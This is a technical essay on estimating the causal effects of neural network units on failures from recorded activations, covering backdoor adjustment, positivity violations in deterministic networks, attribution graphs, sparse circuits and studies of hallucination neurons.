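To see the effect of the missing feature, suppose there are 100 runs for each of the nine combinations. The unit has no effect on failure, but another part of the network mishandles blue, so 30% of runs with a blue object fail and no others do. With the incomplete dictionary, we adjust for "blue circle" and "blue square", which leaves 700 runs where neither is active. The unit is on in 100 of these runs, all with blue triangles, and 30 of them fail. It is off in the other 600, none of which fail. The unit therefore seems to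 raise the failure rate by 30 percentage points.

This is also the only group in which the unit takes both values. With either complete dictionary, the unit would never vary within a group, so we would get no estimate even with a correct graph. The missing information about blue triangles would be in the reconstruction error, which an investigator would have to include among the parents.

The dictionary also determines which effects we can ask about. With the six-feature dictionary, we can ask what happens if "square" is set to zero. The nine-feature dictionary has no "square" unit, and setting "blue square" to zero is a different intervention. Joshi and colleagues make a related point about interpretation, that a dictionary can rebuild the activations well without being the only way to describe them.

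Ordinary neurons at least stay the same for everyone who studies the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) supports using them by arguing that the part of the network behind a behaviour can be compact even when its units are neurons.

### Perturbing one element at a time

Once we have chosen features, we still need to find the arrows between them. Lee and colleagues faced a similar problem in software, where analysing the code can take a lot of computation or produce many false dependences. Their method, Causal Program Dependence Analysis, finds the arrows by experiment. It runs a program on its tests and logs the sequence of values that each element takes. It then overwrites one element at a time, reruns the tests and records which other elements behave differently. For numeric elements, it draws the new values from a normal distribution fitted to the logged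 ones.

An element that can change another is its ancestor, but not necessarily its parent. To find the parents, Lee and colleagues look for a minimal set of ancestors that accounts for all the changes. There may be more than one. Consider these three assignments:

`B = A + 2`

`C = B % 2`

`D = A + C`

The parents of D are A and C. But every change to A also changes B, so B and C account for the observed changes in D just as well. An algorithm that chooses B and C as the parents wrongly includes B and misses A. Lee and colleagues warn that a missing parent can leave a backdoor path open.

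If we had full control over the values, we could test whether B is a parent of D by holding A and C fixed while changing B. D wouldn't change, so B isn't a parent. We can run the same experiment in a network.

The values we set can also mislead us. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, `b` is the remainder when `a` is divided by 3, and `c` records whether `b` is at least 2. When a change to `a` alters `b`, `c` changes two-thirds of the time. When the investigator overwrites `b` directly, `c` changes only half the time, because `b` can now be any whole number instead of 0, 1 or 2. An algorithm that compares these probabilities draws an arrow from `a` to `c` that isn't in the code. Lee and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that ignores the probabilities and looks for the smallest set of ancestors such that, whenever the element changed, at least one of them had changed too.

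That alternative can also be used to detect missing parents. If an element changes when nobody has overwritten it and none of its supposed parents has changed, a parent is missing. In a network, the check needs a threshold, because altering one head will usually shift almost everything after it slightly. We don't need to search for the parents of heads and MLP blocks, because the computation graph already contains the arrows, so the method would be more useful for learned features.

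### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for calculating the arrows between features for a single prompt. The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones, so together the features can replace the MLP blocks.

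This replacement is imperfect, so for a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make all its numbers match the original model's. They also fix the attention weights, and the factors the model uses to rescale its activations, at their values on that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. An arrow's weight is the value of the earlier feature times a constant that depends on the prompt. Finally, they prune the graph, which typically removes nine in ten of its variables and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

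The error terms are substantial. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model, even with a dictionary of 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, even with 30 million. The graph has no arrows into the error terms, although in the real network they depend on earlier units. A later error term may therefore be a descendant of the unit under study even though the graph shows no path from the unit to it, and adjusting for it could remove part of the unit's effect.

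Fixing the attention weights also leaves out causes that act through those weights. In one example, the model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. The word "National" had very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which their method doesn't explain.

The arrows also depend on the dictionary. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate dictionary for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. A cross-layer dictionary replaced all seven with features in layer 1. A later unit whose parent is a layer-7 feature in one graph could therefore have a layer-1 parent in the other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph has a different causal structure from the model. It doesn't show the features for Copenhagen and Denmark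 reinforcing each other over several layers, as the layer-by-layer graph does.

The researchers checked the graphs by suppressing individual features in the original model and measuring the effect on later ones. The graphs' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The researchers also made the same changes in the replacement model and the original. The results were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged increasingly after that. A graph is clearly wrong if suppressing a supposedly important parent leaves the unit unchanged.

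Other groups can now build these graphs. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, in 17 hours on eight GPUs. Its graphs have a replacement score of about 0.8, so about 80% of the influence on the output traces back to the input tokens and the rest to error terms. The score is computed from the graph itself, so a high score doesn't show that the arrows are right.

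Each attribution graph describes one prompt, so it isn't obvious how to use these graphs in a calculation over thousands of runs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that attribution graphs share a stable core of features across prompts, which gives some reason for optimism, but a confounder could still lie outside that core.

A less obvious problem is that pruning can remove a unit's parents from the graph. Mueller re-examined a graph by Marks and colleagues for Pythia 70M, a small language model. One feature in the graph, which helps to continue numbered lists, had no parents. When Mueller made this feature the outcome, in place of the model's prediction, its parents appeared, including detectors for individual numbers and for increasing sequences. They had been left out because their measured effect on the final prediction was too small.

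Omitting a parent is harmless if it affects failure only through the unit. But pruning a network's graph by effect on the output can also discard a confounder whose effects cancel out. Mueller retells a philosophical example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so the boulder makes no overall difference to survival. Yet it causes both the ducking and the danger. If we leave the boulder out, ducking could look useless in a log of many hikes, because hikers who duck may survive no more often than those who don't, most of whom had nothing to avoid.

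### Testing a graph that somebody proposes

In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a small graph and tests whether the network implements it. As Mueller explains, the researcher matches each variable in the graph with part of the network's activations, either by searching or by training a procedure to find the best match. This part can be a group of directions spread over many neurons.

Suppose a network decides whether a + b is greater than c, and we propose that it first calculates the sum, S. We give the activations that are supposed to hold S the values they had on another input, which is called patching. If the original question was whether 3 + 4 is greater than 10 and the other input contained 9 + 6, the network should now answer yes, as if the sum were 15. If it still answers no, either the proposed graph or the match between S and those activations is wrong.

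A successful swap is weaker evidence than it looks. Lin and Liu note that the method assumes the match still holds under intervention and the search has found a real correspondence rather than a statistical artefact. They also describe work by Makelov and colleagues, who patched what seemed to be the right direction for a feature and got the expected change in behaviour, but found that activating a perpendicular direction produced the same change. Researchers still seem to be studying this problem, judging by the title of the 2026 paper *Parasite Features: Causal Abstraction Through Spurious Pathways*.

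The proposed graph is more useful for choosing a unit than for finding its parents. In the example, the graph gives S only two parents, a and b. But the activations that hold S may also carry other information, such as how many digits the numbers have, which could affect failure through a path missing from the graph.

### Learning arrows from recorded activations

Causal discovery tries to recover the graph from data. When only a log is available, the direction of an arrow is often hard to determine, but in a network the order of the layers supplies it. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use this in a method called CircuitLasso. It predicts each unit from all earlier units with a linear regression:

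x_j = Σ_i A_ij x_i + ε_j

The sum runs over earlier units i, and ε_j is the part the regression doesn't predict. A penalty on the size of the coefficients A_ij pushes weak ones to exactly zero, and each nonzero coefficient becomes an arrow.

Yin and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks. They counted how many arrows differed from the true graph. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, compared with 2.98 for the best method based on interventions, but took a third of the time. A nonlinear version averaged 2.84 errors but was slower than both.

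This is impressive for a method that uses only observational data, but 81% of the linear version's errors were missing arrows. These are worse for backdoor adjustment than extra arrows, because a missing parent can leave a backdoor path open. An extra parent from an earlier layer can't open one if the adjustment set also contains all the true parents, though it can reduce overlap.

Yin and colleagues describe the regression as an approximation of the network's nonlinear calculations and warn against reading its coefficients as exact causal effects. They don't assume that the recorded features include every common cause, or that the errors ε_j are independent noise. The activations are deterministic, so the errors come from fitting a linear model to nonlinear calculations.

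When they applied the method to learned features in GPT-2 Small, it drew an arrow from a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They attribute this to the two concepts often occurring in the same sentences. This is the desk fan problem again, and it affects the graph we meant to use to solve it. Another arrow led from eating to hunger, which seems backwards but isn't necessarily a mistake, since a network can detect a word about eating before it represents hunger.

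We can test any of these arrows by intervening. If we change the hunger feature while holding the other earlier features fixed, and the "-self" feature doesn't change, the arrow from the first to the second is false.

### Training networks with fewer arrows

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead change the network itself. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. Nearly every weight in an ordinary (dense) model is non-zero, but in their sparsest models only about one in 1,000 is, so each neuron has very few input and output connections.

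For each of 20 simple tasks involving Python code, they searched the models for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The string-closing circuit has nine connections. In its first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. The attention head described above then finds the mark and copies its type to the position where the string has to end.

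To check a circuit, Gao and colleagues froze every unit outside it at its average value and found that the model could still do the task. If the model had failed, that would have shown that the circuit was missing something important. Setting only the circuit's own units to their averages severely damaged performance. Gao and colleagues say that setting units to their averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

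In one case, the researchers also used the circuit to predict a failure. The bracket-counting head averages its signal over all earlier positions, so a long list should dilute the signal until the model no longer detects that one list is nested inside another. The model did fail this way on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The small circuits are not adjustment sets, however, because they can leave out some of their units' parents. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine. The other connections still exist during ordinary runs, and any that lead into a unit come from that unit's parents. A list of a few dozen connections is still far more manageable than one of 628,000, and a zero weight guarantees that there is no direct connection. The lists get longer for harder tasks. The six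 main channels in the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections, and components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable systems. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned mappings between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change onto the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A parent list from the sparse model would apply to the dense one only if both perform the calculation in the same way. The experiment is evidence that they do, but only for one signal in a four-layer model.

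Reading the weights of an existing model is unlikely to give a similar list. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have their own explanations, but that this isn't true of dense models.

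## Choosing what to adjust for when every unit is computed from its parents

Adjusting for all of a unit's parents satisfies the backdoor criterion, but in a neural network it also makes the unit's effect impossible to estimate, even when every parent is known and logged. The parents determine the unit's value, so among runs with the same parent values there are no different values of the unit to compare.

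### Why fixing the parents leaves no comparison

A unit T in a trained network is a fixed function of its parents, T = f(parents), with no random disturbance. So for any combination of parent values p,

P(T = t | parents = p) = 1 if t = f(p), and 0 otherwise

Only one of the two values of T we want to compare can equal f(p), so overlap fails for every p, as it did when a thermostat controlled the pump operator's fan.

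Collecting more runs doesn't create overlap. A run with a combination of parent values already seen repeats its group's value of T, and a run with a new combination starts a new group with a single value. Under Zivich and colleagues' distinction, this lack of overlap is structural rather than due to chance.

Purely structural positivity violations are hard to find in medicine. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, argue that even where a treatment is illegal or harmful for some patients, a few of them will probably get it anyway, so most supposedly structural violations are extreme shortages of data. In a network where every unit is computed from its parents, the violation is structural because a unit can take only one value once its parents' values are fixed.

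Comparing runs with almost the same parent values doesn't help much either. If f is smooth, those runs also have almost the same T. Two runs with clearly different values of T usually have clearly different parents, which could explain any difference in failure.

Zivich and colleagues list several ways to change the question when overlap fails. An investigator can drop the groups without overlap, or ask about a rule that changes the treatment only where the data contain an alternative. But these options need at least one group with overlap. Without one, the data identify only the average outcome under the treatments that occurred, which here is the failure rate already in the log. Asking about a small shift in the treatment doesn't solve this problem. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) states that such questions require that the shifted value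 could have occurred at the same values of the adjustment variables, which is impossible for a unit whose parents are all fixed.

A more sophisticated formula wouldn't help either. The backdoor formula is one result of Pearl's do-calculus, a general set of rules for deriving effects from recorded data. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) shows that these rules aren't sound without a positivity assumption.

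Chen and Darwiche work out when a positivity assumption is compatible with variables determined by their parents. The two can conflict when the assumption involves such a variable and a set that blocks every directed path to it from the undetermined variables. In a network, only the inputs are undetermined. Adjusting for a set that blocks every path from the input to a unit, such as the unit's parents or the full prompt, therefore fixes the unit's value and leaves no different values to compare. A usable set must leave some path from the input to the unit open, and the variation that reaches the unit along that path must not bias the estimate.

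### Three small networks

The three networks in this example are invented, and the later arguments about layers and the residual stream are derived here from the backdoor criterion rather than taken from published results.

Each network takes two input bits, U and V, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each has two hidden units that do the same calculation:

B = C = ReLU(U + V − 1)

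ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so B and C are 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The networks differ only in their output, and an output of 1 counts as a failure. The output is C in network P, B in network Q, and U in network R, where a direct connection carries U past the hidden layer.

Each row below makes up a quarter of the runs.

| U | V | B | C | Failure in P | Failure in Q | Failure in R |
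|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We want to know the effect of B on failure. In P, setting B to 1 or 0 makes no difference, because the output copies C. In Q, setting B switches the failure on or off in every run. The effect is therefore 0 in P and 1 in Q.

But P and Q produce exactly the same recorded data. Any calculation that uses only these data must give the same answer for both networks, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. The graph doesn't help if it contains every arrow that the architecture allows, because then it is the same for both networks too, with arrows from U and V to B and C, and from B and C to the failure. In a network this small, we could read the output weights and see which of the last two arrows has no effect. In a large network, most of the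 arrows have some effect, and the graph doesn't record how much. (Ablating B would tell P from Q immediately.)

Suppose we adjust for U alone. When U is 0, B is always 0, so we can't compare different values of B in that group. When U is 1, B equals V, and the network fails exactly when B is 1. The estimated effect is 1 in both networks, which is right for Q and wrong for P. In P, the path B ← V → C → failure is still open. Adjusting for V as well would block it, but then B would have only one value in each group.

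Leaving out a parent can be safe, as in R. R fails in every run where B is 1 and in a third of the runs where B is 0, so the raw difference in failure rate is 2/3. B has no effect on the failure, and the difference comes from U, which affects both. If we adjust for U, the group with U = 1 still contains both values of B, and every run in it fails, so the estimated effect is 0, which is correct.

| Network | Raw difference | Adjusted for U (runs with U = 1) | Adjusted for U and V | True average effect of B |
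|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | No comparison | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | No comparison | 1 |
| R | 2/3 | 0 | No comparison | 0 |

In all three networks, B varies among runs with U = 1 only because we left V out of the adjustment set. In Q and R, this variation is as good as randomizing B, because V can affect the failure only through B. In P, V also affects the failure through C. Variation in B from an omitted parent is useful only if that parent has no open path to the failure except through B.

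Even in R, the estimate covers only the runs with U = 1. Suppose we change R so that it fails whenever U or B is 1. The log stays the same, because B is never 1 when U is 0. But setting B to 1 would now cause a failure in every run with U = 0, so the average effect over all runs would be 1/2, while the adjusted estimate would still be 0.

### Independence doesn't mean there is no effect

If we fix U and V in network Q, B and the failure are both constant. They are therefore statistically independent, even though B is the only direct cause of the failure.

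The usual rule for reading independence from a causal graph is d-separation. A set Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, in the same sense of "blocks" as in the backdoor criterion. The two variables are then independent given Z. The graph's basic assumption is that each variable, given its parents, is independent of the variables before it. Geiger and Pearl (2013) prove in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, first presented in 1988, that d-separation finds every independence that follows from this assumption.

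If a variable is determined by its parents, then given those parents it is independent of every other variable, including the ones it affects. Ordinary d-separation doesn't capture all of these independences, so two variables in a neural network's graph can be unassociated even when a path between them is open. Geiger and Pearl describe an extended rule in which a path is also blocked if Z determines any variable on it. *Causal Networks* (2013) shows that this rule is sound.

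Chen and Darwiche give a simple procedure for applying a rule of this kind that Geiger, Verma and Pearl published in 1990:

1. Start with the variables in Z.
2. Add every determined variable whose parents are all in the set.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes, then apply ordinary d-separation.

The procedure is a quick way to spot a useless adjustment set. If we start with a transformer's full prompt, the second step adds the units in the first layer, then those in the second, and eventually every unit in the network. Adjusting for the exact prompt therefore fixes a unit in layer 20 completely, even though the prompt contains none of that unit's direct parents.

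Determinism can also help. In one of Chen and Darwiche's examples, a confounder is unrecorded, but a recorded variable determines it. Fixing the recorded variable also fixes the confounder, so the effect becomes identifiable. An investigator studying a network therefore doesn't have to log a confounder that the logged units determine. The unit under study must still vary when those logged units are fixed.

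### Adjusting for other units in the same layer

We can also block a backdoor path at a point between the confounder and the failure. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) is about separating the effects of an operation from those of the anaesthetic given with it. It also considers groups of patients in which one treatment never occurs, where an investigator can sometimes adjust for a variable that carries the confounder's effect to the outcome, if the treatment doesn't affect that variable. In a network, the obvious candidates are the other units in T's layer.

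In a plain layered network, where each layer reads only the layer before it, the other units in T's layer block every backdoor path from T to the output. Such a path starts by going back to the previous layer. To reach the output, it must come forward again through another unit in T's layer, because no arrow skips a layer. The path leaves that unit along an outgoing arrow, so the unit isn't a collider, and fixing it blocks the path. The other units also aren't descendants of T, because no arrows run between units in the same layer.

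A path may also run outside the network, from the topic of a question through the correct answer to the failure. T's parents block this path, but its neighbours in the layer might not, so the adjustment set should also include the correct answer.

This gives us a valid adjustment set that doesn't contain T's parents. Whether T still varies when we hold that set fixed depends on the network. In P and Q, the only other unit in the layer is C, which always equals B, so holding C fixed also fixes B and leaves nothing to compare. If C were a copy of U instead, B would still vary among runs with C = 1. The comparison would also be fair, because V could affect the output only through B.

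In a wide layer, the values of the other units can determine T. Suppose a layer has 100 ReLU units, each reading the same 50 inputs. Every active unit other than T gives one linear equation in the inputs. If 50 of these equations are independent, we can solve for all 50 inputs and calculate T. With only ten units in the layer, the other nine give at most nine equations, so T can usually still vary.

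Even then, two different prompts are unlikely to match exactly on nine real-valued activations, so the investigator would have to compare runs that are merely similar. This is more promising than looking for near matches on the parents, because runs that are similar on nine units can still have quite different values of T. But the comparison is approximate and relies on the remaining small differences being unimportant.

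### The residual stream carries the parents past the layer

Transformers aren't plain layered networks, because of the residual stream. If r is the stream that an MLP block reads at some position, the stream afterwards is r plus the block's output. So r continues to the later layers, and the path

block ← r → later layers → failure

doesn't pass through any other unit in the block's layer. We have to fix r to block it. But r is the block's entire input, so fixing r also fixes the block's output, along with the value of every neuron inside it. It doesn't help to fix only what later layers read at that position, with the block's own contribution subtracted, because what remains is r.

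An attention head reads earlier positions too, but in most layers the result is the same. The streams at those positions also continue past the head, and heads in later layers can read them, so each stream can affect both the head under study and the failure. Holding all of them constant also holds the head's output constant, because it is computed from them.

A head in the last layer appears to be an exception. Suppose that failure depends only on the next token, so that only the final position matters after this layer. The streams at earlier positions can then affect the prediction only through this layer's heads at the final position, because no later head reads them. We can therefore block every backdoor path through the network by fixing the final position's stream before the layer and the other heads' outputs at that position. The head under study reads the earlier positions, which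 can still vary, so on the graph it seems free to vary too.

However, the stream at the final position contains a great deal of information about the streams at earlier positions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when the initial weights are random, and they also prove that ordinary training doesn't create any. A transformer built from sufficiently smooth functions depends smoothly on its weights, so the vectors for any two prompts coincide either for all possible weights or only for a set of weights with probability zero. The first case is impossible because one can easily construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors.

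The proof doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero, or rounding in computer arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared billions of pairs of prompts in six language models and found no two with the same vector. In the individual layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-3 models, even the closest pairs were well apart. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a layer's vectors at all positions. It works from left to right, trying tokens until one reproduces the next recorded vector.

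Holding the stream at the final position exactly fixed therefore almost certainly fixes the prompt, and with it the head, so the apparent exception disappears under exact matching. It may remain under approximate matching, since two prompts can have similar streams at the final position while the head copies different information from earlier positions. But the small differences between the streams could include the confounder we wanted to hold fixed.

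A model with only one layer is different because, before that layer, the residual stream at the final position contains only the last token and its position, so many prompts share it exactly. The head's output can then vary while the stream is held fixed, unless the outputs of the other heads are enough to identify the rest of the prompt.

### What still varies in UniVal

UniVal adjusts each assignment in a program for the variables that the assignment uses, so it should have the same problem. One of the conditions in the Closure Compiler example is

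`P3_1 = (0 <= charno)`

Küçük and colleagues give `charno`, the column number, as the variable to record for adjustment here. But `charno` determines `P3_1`. If `charno` is 12, `P3_1` is true in every run, so the log has no data on what would happen at that column number if `P3_1` were false.

Other assignments keep some variation because some of their parents aren't recorded. The program gets `charno` from an object called `error`. UniVal doesn't handle such objects, so it can't adjust for `error`, and `charno` can still vary. But `error` also holds other information about the error that the message describes, so it could affect failure in other ways and may play the same role as V in network P. Similarly, if nobody logs the line length that the faulty condition `P3_0` checks, `P3_0` can vary among runs with the same `charno`, but comparing those runs is fair only if the length has no other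 open route to failure.

UniVal still produces a score for `P3_1`, because a random forest returns a prediction for any combination of values, including impossible ones. For a run with `charno` = 12, UniVal uses the forest to predict the failure rate with `P3_1` set to false. Each tree divides the runs into groups by splitting on one variable at a time, then predicts the failure rate of the matching group. Changing `P3_1` doesn't affect the prediction of a tree that splits only on `charno`, but a tree that splits on `P3_1` will use the failure rate of runs with a negative column number.

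We can calculate what this does in networks P and Q. Suppose the forest predicts failure from U, V and B, and each split uses a variable chosen at random from those that still vary within the group. With enough runs, the trees divide into three equal parts:

- A third split on B first. This separates the failures perfectly, so the estimated effect is 1.
- A third split on U and V, in either order, and never use B. Their estimate is 0.
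- A third split on U or V first and then on B. They use B only in the half of the runs where the first variable is 1, so their estimate is 1/2.

The average is 1/2 for both networks. If each split uses the most informative variable instead, every tree starts with B and the estimate is 1, again for both. The true effect is 0 in one network and 1 in the other, so the forest's estimate depends on the splitting rule rather than on which network produced the data.

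Zivich and colleagues show a similar sensitivity with real software settings. They used a random forest to estimate how likely people were to take an action, in a table where one group contained nobody who hadn't taken it. When each final group in a tree had to contain at least ten people, the estimates were close to those of a standard logistic regression. When the minimum was five, the forest gave a probability of zero, and the effect could not be calculated. Ring and Schomaker explain that tree-based methods rely mainly on nearby data, whereas in a standard linear regression every data point can influence the whole line. Where there are no data, the answers from both methods come from the model's assumptions.

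UniVal's good results on Defects4J are consistent with this, because a ranking can be useful even if the scores are poor estimates of causal effects, as long as faulty statements tend to score higher than correct ones. The results don't show that UniVal has solved the overlap problem, and we can't assume that its scores would be as useful in a network, where an investigator can log every parent.

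### Overlap with many covariates

Adjusting for most of a unit's parents, and leaving out just enough of them for the unit to vary, involves a tradeoff that *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes in general terms. Adding covariates (the variables we adjust for) usually makes it more plausible that we have dealt with confounding, but it also makes the treatment easier to predict, so overlap becomes less plausible.

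D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, calculate how restrictive the overlap requirement becomes as the number of covariates grows. They consider a treatment with two values, such as a unit that is on or off. Many estimation methods need strict overlap, which means that the probability of the unit being on lies between η and 1 − η for all values of the covariates, where η is some fixed number above zero. Without strict overlap, some groups contain so few runs with the unit on, or so few with it off, that the estimate can become extremely noisy.

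Their main result limits how much the covariates can differ between runs with the unit on and runs with it off. In the simplest case, the unit is on in half of all runs, and the p covariates are independent with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The average difference between the two groups' means is then at most

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

With η = 0.1, the numerator is about 2.67. The layer 20 head in the earlier example has 628 parents at each position. If we adjusted for 628 covariates of this kind, their means could differ by no more than 0.11 standard deviations on average. For all 628,000 parents at the thousandth token, the limit would be 0.003. Parents that influence a unit often differ between runs with the unit on and runs with it off, so the requirement is hard to meet with this many parents.

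Activations in a real network are correlated, which loosens the limit. If nearly all the variation in the covariates lies along a few directions, the average difference can stay large however many covariates there are. D'Amour and colleagues also show that strict overlap is easier to satisfy if the treatment depends only on a few covariates or a simple summary of them. But the investigator then has to assume that this summary is also enough to control confounding.

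The same paper suggests a practical check. Under strict overlap, no method can predict the unit's state from the covariates with accuracy above 1 − η. If a classifier predicts it correctly in 99% of runs, η can be at most 0.01. When the covariates include all the unit's parents, the network's own formula predicts the state perfectly, so η would have to be zero.

Researchers often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping the cases whose treatment is too predictable. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if the best possible classifier predicts treatment with accuracy a, the share of runs with a probability of treatment between η and 1 − η is at most (1 − a)/η. With 99% accuracy and η = 0.1, we could keep at most 10% of the runs, and the estimate would describe only those runs unless the effect is the same everywhere. With perfect accuracy, we could keep none. These limits apply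 to the whole population of runs, so logging more runs doesn't relax them.

Instead of dropping runs, we can drop covariates, which Ring and Schomaker describe as exchanging bias from poor overlap for bias from confounding. D'Amour and colleagues want methods that remove only information that helps predict the treatment and isn't needed to control confounding. They compare this to the advice not to adjust for instrumental variables, which influence the treatment but can affect the outcome only through it. Once we have fixed U, V is an instrumental variable for B in networks Q and R, but not in P. Since P and Q have the same log, we can't tell from the log alone whether V is an instrumental variable.

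## When an adjusted estimate from recorded activations can still work

Someone who can rerun a network and set its units has little need for an adjusted estimate. Adjustment would be most useful to someone who has a log of activations and failures but can't repeat the runs with a unit changed. The estimate can be right if whatever makes the unit vary affects the failure only through that unit. This rarely happens by accident in a network, but the people running the model can arrange it in advance.

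### When only a log survives

Failures of AI agents are obvious candidates for an adjusted estimate from recorded activations. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a browser or an email account. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that an agent's changes to outside systems are irreversible, and that text logs don't contain enough information to rebuild the hidden state of those systems.

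Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured the problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They took 71 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4o and executed its recorded code again, without calling the model. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced the same printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did. In 22 of the 26 extra runs, only the printed text had failed to match before. But matching on everything they checked didn't guarantee the same hidden state. In one case, two matching replays received an identical request for a password reset code and wrote different data to the database, because their random-number generators were at different points.

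Replay therefore works fairly well in a simulator but is harder on the open internet. Even when nobody can replay the environment, we can still intervene if we have the model and the text it read. We can run the model on that text, set a unit's activation and see whether the next action changes, but we can't find out whether the new action would have prevented the failure. We need recorded activations only when we can't run the model, for example because its provider has withdrawn it or because an outside auditor receives data but no access to the model.

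An adjusted estimate also requires saved activations. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the residual stream alone takes up about 295 megabytes in a model with 36 layers and a stream of 4,096 two-byte numbers. A developer would probably save only some runs or some units, and any unit left out could be a missing parent.

When an agent's run can be replayed, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures a step's effect directly by resampling that step and comparing the distributions of outcomes. Without replay, a person or a language model often reads the finished transcript and names the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that such labels can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Adjustment is meant to make that distinction.

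### What researchers have estimated from logged activations

Several recent studies rank neurons using recorded activations, mostly to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while a model answered trivia questions. They then fit a logistic regression to predict hallucination from these contributions, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. In Mistral-7B, about one neuron in 3,000 remained, and these neurons predicted hallucination with 78% accuracy, compared with 62% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

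This regression adjusts each neuron for the wrong set of variables. The set includes neurons in later layers, which can be descendants of the neuron under study, and omits attention heads, which can be its parents. Gao, Chen and colleagues treat the result as a correlation and follow it with an intervention that scales the neurons' activations. Larger scaling factors generally made the models more compliant, for example more willing to accept a false premise.

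Interventions aimed at hallucination itself have had weaker results:

- *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that setting such neurons to zero changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.
- *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found significant effects that random neurons didn't reproduce, but they were small. Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points on one dataset and 0.9 on another, although one might have expected accuracy to rise.
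- Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, could detect hallucinations in medical answers quite well from activations, and 500 random neurons worked almost as well as the best selection. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, changing the selected neurons didn't give reliable control over hallucination.

A neuron's high position in a ranking computed from recorded activations is therefore poor evidence that changing the neuron would help. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which ranks neurons in a similar way, includes the same caution about its own results.

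CircuitLasso comes closest to adjusting for parents, because it regresses each unit on all earlier units. But when Yin and colleagues add an outcome, they regress it on the features of a single layer. In their main example, the outcome is whether a sentence is grammatical, which no feature of the model can cause.

In another experiment, their regression does measure an effect. They trained a linear classifier to predict people's professions from a language model's features, using biographies in which profession and gender were correlated. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, so each coefficient is that feature's effect on the score. They then set to zero the features that had large coefficients and tracked gender. In Pythia-70M, a small model, this raised accuracy on balanced data from 61.9% to 90.5%. It worked because the researchers had built the last step and knew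 it was linear, whereas the rest of a network is more complicated.

None of these studies adjusts for a unit's parents when estimating the unit's effect on failure, and apparently no other published study does. Zhu and colleagues deal with confounding by intervening on attention heads, replacing their outputs with values from a clean run.

### Changing the question to restore overlap

Zivich and colleagues offer three remedies for missing overlap: changing the population, changing the quantity being estimated, or relying on a parametric model, which is an equation whose form we assume in advance. The first two help only where there is some overlap, so we have to begin with an adjustment set that omits some parents or describes them coarsely.

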